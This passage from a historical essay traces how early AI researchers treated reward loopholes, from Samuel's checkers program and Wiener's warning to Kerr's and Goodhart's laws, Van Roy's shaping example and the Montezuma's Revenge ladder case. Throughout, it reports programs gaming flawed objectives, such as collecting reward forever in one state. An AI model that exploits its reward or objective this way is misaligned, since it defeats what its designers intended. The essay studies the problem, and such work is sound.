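Samuel's own checkers program shows a mild gap between instruction and purpose. Barto notes that it measured its progress by its advantage in pieces, which usually goes with winning. Wiener remarked that checkers programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as in the middle of the game. Counting pieces probably gave them little help there, since a player two pieces ahead can move back and forth indefinitely and stay two pieces ahead.

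Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later, when he drafted comments on an older paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He wrote that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 opinion that the dangers of machines were only those of human stupidity in material form.

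Researchers seldom cited Wiener's 1960 warning, and the reasons have to be inferred. His conditions did not fit their work. A simulated creature acts quickly, but Sims could watch it fall over, change the test and run it again the same day. Wiener also gave engineers no method for checking a machine's purpose, and few people were building the kind of machine he had in mind. Barto recalls that reinforcement learning stayed on the margins of AI until relatively recently, partly because many researchers who thought they were studying trial and error were actually training programs on correct answers.

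Interest in Wiener's warning grew among people already worried about AI. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how much the article overlaps with later discussions of AI risk. Barto quoted Wiener's 1964 version of the monkey's paw in 2019, and Van Roy's (2025) notes for a Stanford lecture, *Reward Learning*, quote the 1960 warning on the first page.

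### Small harms and successful patches

Barto, looking back on forty years in reinforcement learning, supports the idea that loopholes did little harm. He writes that "perverse literalness" is less of a problem in simulated environments, where the most notable applications had taken place. His student Robert Crites trained programs to control four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. Each practised for 60,000 hours of simulated time, nearly seven years, in four days of training.

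If one of these programs had learned to save 99 passengers five seconds each by making one person on the top floor wait an extra eight minutes, the average wait would have fallen. The passengers were simulated, so no real person would have been delayed. Crites never tried the programs in a real building because he took a job in a different field as soon as he finished his doctorate.

The timing also suggests that higher stakes led researchers to think about loopholes more generally. Ronald and Sipper called for rigorous testing in 2001, when they imagined companies selling evolved robots. Amodei and his colleagues framed loopholes as a safety problem in 2016, when they expected learning programs to do more in the world. But higher stakes did not always have this effect. Thibault's group was designing a lens for factory production, and when the design proved too sensitive to manufacturing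 errors, they proposed adding one more objective.

The small harm loopholes caused also explains researchers' lack of alarm better than their lack of curiosity. Tierra's parasites hurt nobody, and Ray built his reputation on them. If harmless loopholes that resembled biology were interesting enough to publish, researchers must have had another reason for finding loopholes dull when they looked like mistakes.

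Practitioners may have treated loopholes as routine partly because their patches worked, and a researcher whose patch works has no obvious reason to keep thinking about the fault. Letting bodies settle before the test got rid of Sims's towers, and Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg's users eventually got proper repairs in all the cases they describe.

However, other projects needed more than one patch. Krčah's second score for jumping produced the somersaulting poles, the physicists' corrected energy model led to another impossible arrangement of carbon, and Ofria needed a second fix because random test inputs only partly worked.

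The published record probably makes patches look more reliable than they were. Lehman writes that researchers are unlikely to pursue or publish experiments in which an easy-to-compute fitness measure fails. If each patch had an even chance of working and researchers gave up after three failures, seven projects in eight would end with a working objective and one in eight would go unpublished. Readers would see only working objectives, although half of all the patches had failed.

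It is also unclear why the successful patches held. The search may have been too weak to find the next loophole, as OpenAI's later experience with more capable models suggests. Or there may have been little left to exploit, because many simulated worlds were very simple. Running a modern optimiser on Sims's patched score in a faithful copy of his simulator could help distinguish the two explanations. New loopholes would suggest that his original search was too weak, while finding none would make the simplicity of his world the better explanation.

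### Blame, journals and separate fields

Lehman writes that, in his own field, a failed fitness function can be seen as the experimenter's failure, and that this is one reason such cases often go unreported. This is consistent with how Randløv and Alstrøm blamed their reinforcement function when their bicycle rode in circles.

Researchers' tendency to blame themselves for loopholes explains why they said little about them better than it explains why they didn't study them as a general problem. People can study mistakes together even when they blame someone for them, as software testing does with programmers' errors. Ng, Harada and Russell also treated the bicycle as a designer's mistake, and within a year of the original paper they had proved a theorem about the whole family of shaping errors. For self-blame to explain the lack of general study, researchers must also have thought that their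 mistakes had little in common. The old saying that an evolutionary algorithm will find any bug in a fitness function suggests that many of them knew otherwise.

Publishing conventions have a similar limitation. They kept cases out of papers, but they did not apply to conference talks, where people told the stories for laughs, or to lectures, where teachers copied Russell and Norvig's dirt score without the warning. If researchers had been sitting on a general theory that no journal would print, traces of it should have turned up in such places. (Wiener, admittedly with a bigger name than most, had got his into *Science*.)

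Journals may have had more influence on what people chose to study. A doctoral student who can publish a paper about a robot that walks, but not one about five scoring functions that failed to make it walk, will reasonably focus on getting the robot to walk. This is an inference about incentives, and none of the researchers quoted here describes making that choice.

Barto gives a good example of how little neighbouring fields could know about each other. In the 1950s, Samuel and the applied mathematician Richard Bellman both found ways to judge a situation by the situations that can follow it. If $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$, the basic idea, leaving out rewards along the way, is

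$$V(s)=\max_a V(s'_a)$$

where $s'_a$ is the situation that follows action $a$. Samuel's program used a version of this for board positions, allowing for an opponent who would choose the lowest value instead of the highest. Bellman used it for sequences of decisions in general. Barto and his colleagues found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications or to Samuel in Bellman's. He thinks there was simply too little contact between early AI and the fields of control engineering and operations research.

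If two people with such similar methods could miss each other's work, a geologist with absurd rock layouts was unlikely to come across a paper on bicycles. But separation cannot explain what happened within evolutionary computation, where researchers shared mailing lists, conferences and a proverb about fitness-function bugs. Krčah built directly on Sims's work and still got towers. Differences in vocabulary can't have done much to obscure Wiener's warning either, because he wrote it in ordinary English.

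### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Outside computing, people had been describing loopholes in general terms since at least 1975, when the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, summarises Kerr's example of American soldiers, who wanted to go home. In the Second World War they could not go home until the war was won, but in Vietnam a soldier went home at the end of his tour of duty, whoever was winning. His superiors hoped for victory but rewarded him for getting through his tour.

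*On Folly of Universities* (2013) discusses another of Kerr's examples, in which society hopes that university teachers will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*, a podcast episode about Kerr's article, identifies the same pattern in his cases from politics, business and the public sector, though it describes some of them as peculiar to 1975.

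Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a different problem in the same year. He observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. For example, if growth in one kind of bank deposit has usually come before inflation, the central bank might limit those deposits. Banks and their customers can then move the money into accounts that the limit does not cover, and the deposit figures predict inflation much less well. Lehman quotes the familiar version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from the 1990s.

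Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, if a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers may spend the year drilling test questions, which makes the scores less informative and the teaching worse.

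These ideas match different cases in machine learning. Rewarding a vacuum cleaner for the dirt it collects while hoping for a clean floor is an example of Kerr's folly. Semblance fits Goodhart's law better, because it stopped being a useful guide once a program searched for high semblance values. Russell and Norvig's English tutor, whose goal is a high test score, is open to the distortion that Campbell described.

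The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again has a very close historical parallel. Lehman describes how the French colonial authorities in Hanoi, hoping to exterminate the rats, paid people for rat tails, which led people to farm rats. The payments rewarded each rat killed but subtracted nothing for rats bred, so someone who bred and killed 100 rats earned 100 payments and left the city with as many rats as before.

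Engineers could have known about this work, because the *IEEE Engineering Management Review* reprinted Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1978). In his update of the article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) also applied the argument beyond institutions. He wrote that most organisms, whether "monkeys, rats, or human beings", find out which activities bring rewards and then do those things, or at least pretend to. Apart from the pretending, this resembles a basic description of reinforcement learning.

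Sims in 1994 and Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 explained the exploits they reported without drawing on Kerr, Goodhart or Campbell. Amodei and colleagues discussed Goodhart's law in 2016, and Lehman and colleagues cited both Goodhart's and Campbell's laws in 2018. In 2019, Barto drew on King Midas, Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but his reference list doesn't include Kerr, Goodhart or Campbell. This pattern supports the idea that researchers had seen the problem as one of human affairs, but these are only a few prominent works, and a proper test would require counting citations before 2015.

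The idea may have failed to transfer because readers took Kerr's article to be about people putting themselves first. A soldier or a professor usually knows what the institution hopes for, so it is natural to explain their behaviour by self-interest. A genetic algorithm has no self-interest and does not know what its designer hopes for, so those readers might not have seen the article's relevance to a falling tower.

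Bad rewards are also less dangerous in an institution because people know what others want. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994), whose title answers Kerr's, argues that an organisation cannot supply all the goodness itself, and that expecting it to demeans its members. Many professors teach well out of professional pride, without being paid extra for it, but a program that controls a vacuum cleaner has no such motive to keep the floor clean.

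Kerr's remedy would not have helped engineers much. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), he encouraged organisations to align their rewards with the behaviour they wanted. It criticises later research on accounting and control for concentrating on pay plans, as if measuring and rewarding people were enough to produce that behaviour, and neglecting companies' other ways of influencing it. The designer of a reinforcement learner has few other ways to influence its behaviour. By the 1990s, textbooks already advised designers to reward what they wanted, but designers had difficulty finding a formula for it.

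### The case for moving on

Researchers in the 1990s had good reasons to patch a loophole and carry on. They could see the failures and repeat the experiments, and a simulated creature could not injure anyone. Wiener's warning hardly applied to such work under the conditions he had set for it.

Researchers had no general remedy for loopholes. As late as 2019, Lehman wrote that nobody knew how to put everything people care about into an objective, or how to learn it reliably from data. By patching loopholes, Sims could evolve creatures that walked and swam without waiting for a solution to that problem, and he learned what was wrong with his simulator.

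Repairing a particular loophole often produced useful knowledge. A better integration method makes a simulator more accurate for every creature, and randomising the order of food and poison makes an experiment on learning more informative. Investigating an overflow error led Feldt towards a new way of testing software. A general theory of objectives probably would not have produced any of these results.

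A rough calculation with invented figures also favours patching. Suppose a typical project needs two one-day patches, and one person could develop a general method in three years, or about 690 working days. The method would have to replace the patches in 345 projects before it saved any time. Few researchers run that many projects in a career, and none could be sure that the three years would produce anything.

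Barto takes some comfort from the long history of optimisation. Engineers and architects have used it for hundreds of years, he writes, and have learned to manage its risks. Control engineers have always had to deal with automatic systems whose behaviour could be catastrophic. On this view, a loophole is an ordinary hazard of a powerful tool. Barto thinks developers who use the tool in more dangerous settings are obliged to adapt the precautions from older fields.

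Samuel's scepticism was reasonable on the evidence he had in 1981. He pointed out that Wiener had been a poor forecaster, who expected the automatic factory too soon and thought some kinds of information processing would remain beyond computers. Computers had done a great deal of good, and in the previous two decades there had been few real accidents caused by machines following instructions too literally.

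### What routine treatment cost

A general method that isn't worth developing for one project could still save time across a whole field. If a thousand projects each lose two days to patches, the total is 2,000 days, nearly three times as long as the hypothetical method would take to develop. Everyone would benefit from the method, but no single group would save enough time to justify developing it. This is a familiar reason for a field to neglect a shared problem, although there is no direct evidence that researchers in the 1990s thought about it this way.

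Lehman notes that each new task requires expertise and trial and error to produce a reliable fitness function, which makes it harder for evolutionary researchers to explore new tasks quickly and safely, especially on physical robots. He also thinks these researchers may have led the field to underestimate how common and important loopholes are by habitually leaving them out of papers. The failed runs were no longer available when people later wanted to know how often loopholes occurred.

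Theory may have suffered too. Van Roy's lecture notes contain an example simple enough to have been worked out decades earlier. A program spends a long time in an ordinary state, where it gets no reward. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

Suppose the ordinary state lasts 99 steps on average and the goal is worth 20 points. A program that keeps repeating the cycle earns 19 points every 101 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of a penalty of 1, knowing that it leads to the goal. This reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

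| Behaviour | Designer's reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

The program does best by staying in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. Van Roy cites a theorem from a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and himself showing that, in this example, even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach. Sutton and Barto warned against the same confusion in 1998, when they advised against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces.

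The delay was only partly due to neglect. Ng and his colleagues had dealt with a large part of the problem in 1999, when they showed how to reward progress without changing the best policy. Their work is also the best evidence that more attention would have helped, since it started from a known failure, a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect reward, and produced a formula that other people could use.

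How much more the field could have achieved is uncertain. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment in which a program learned its reward from people's choices between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, even though nobody had written a bad reward formula. Van Roy's explanation is that people tend to prefer clips in which the player gets closer to something useful, and the program took this preference as a reward for being at the top of the ladder.
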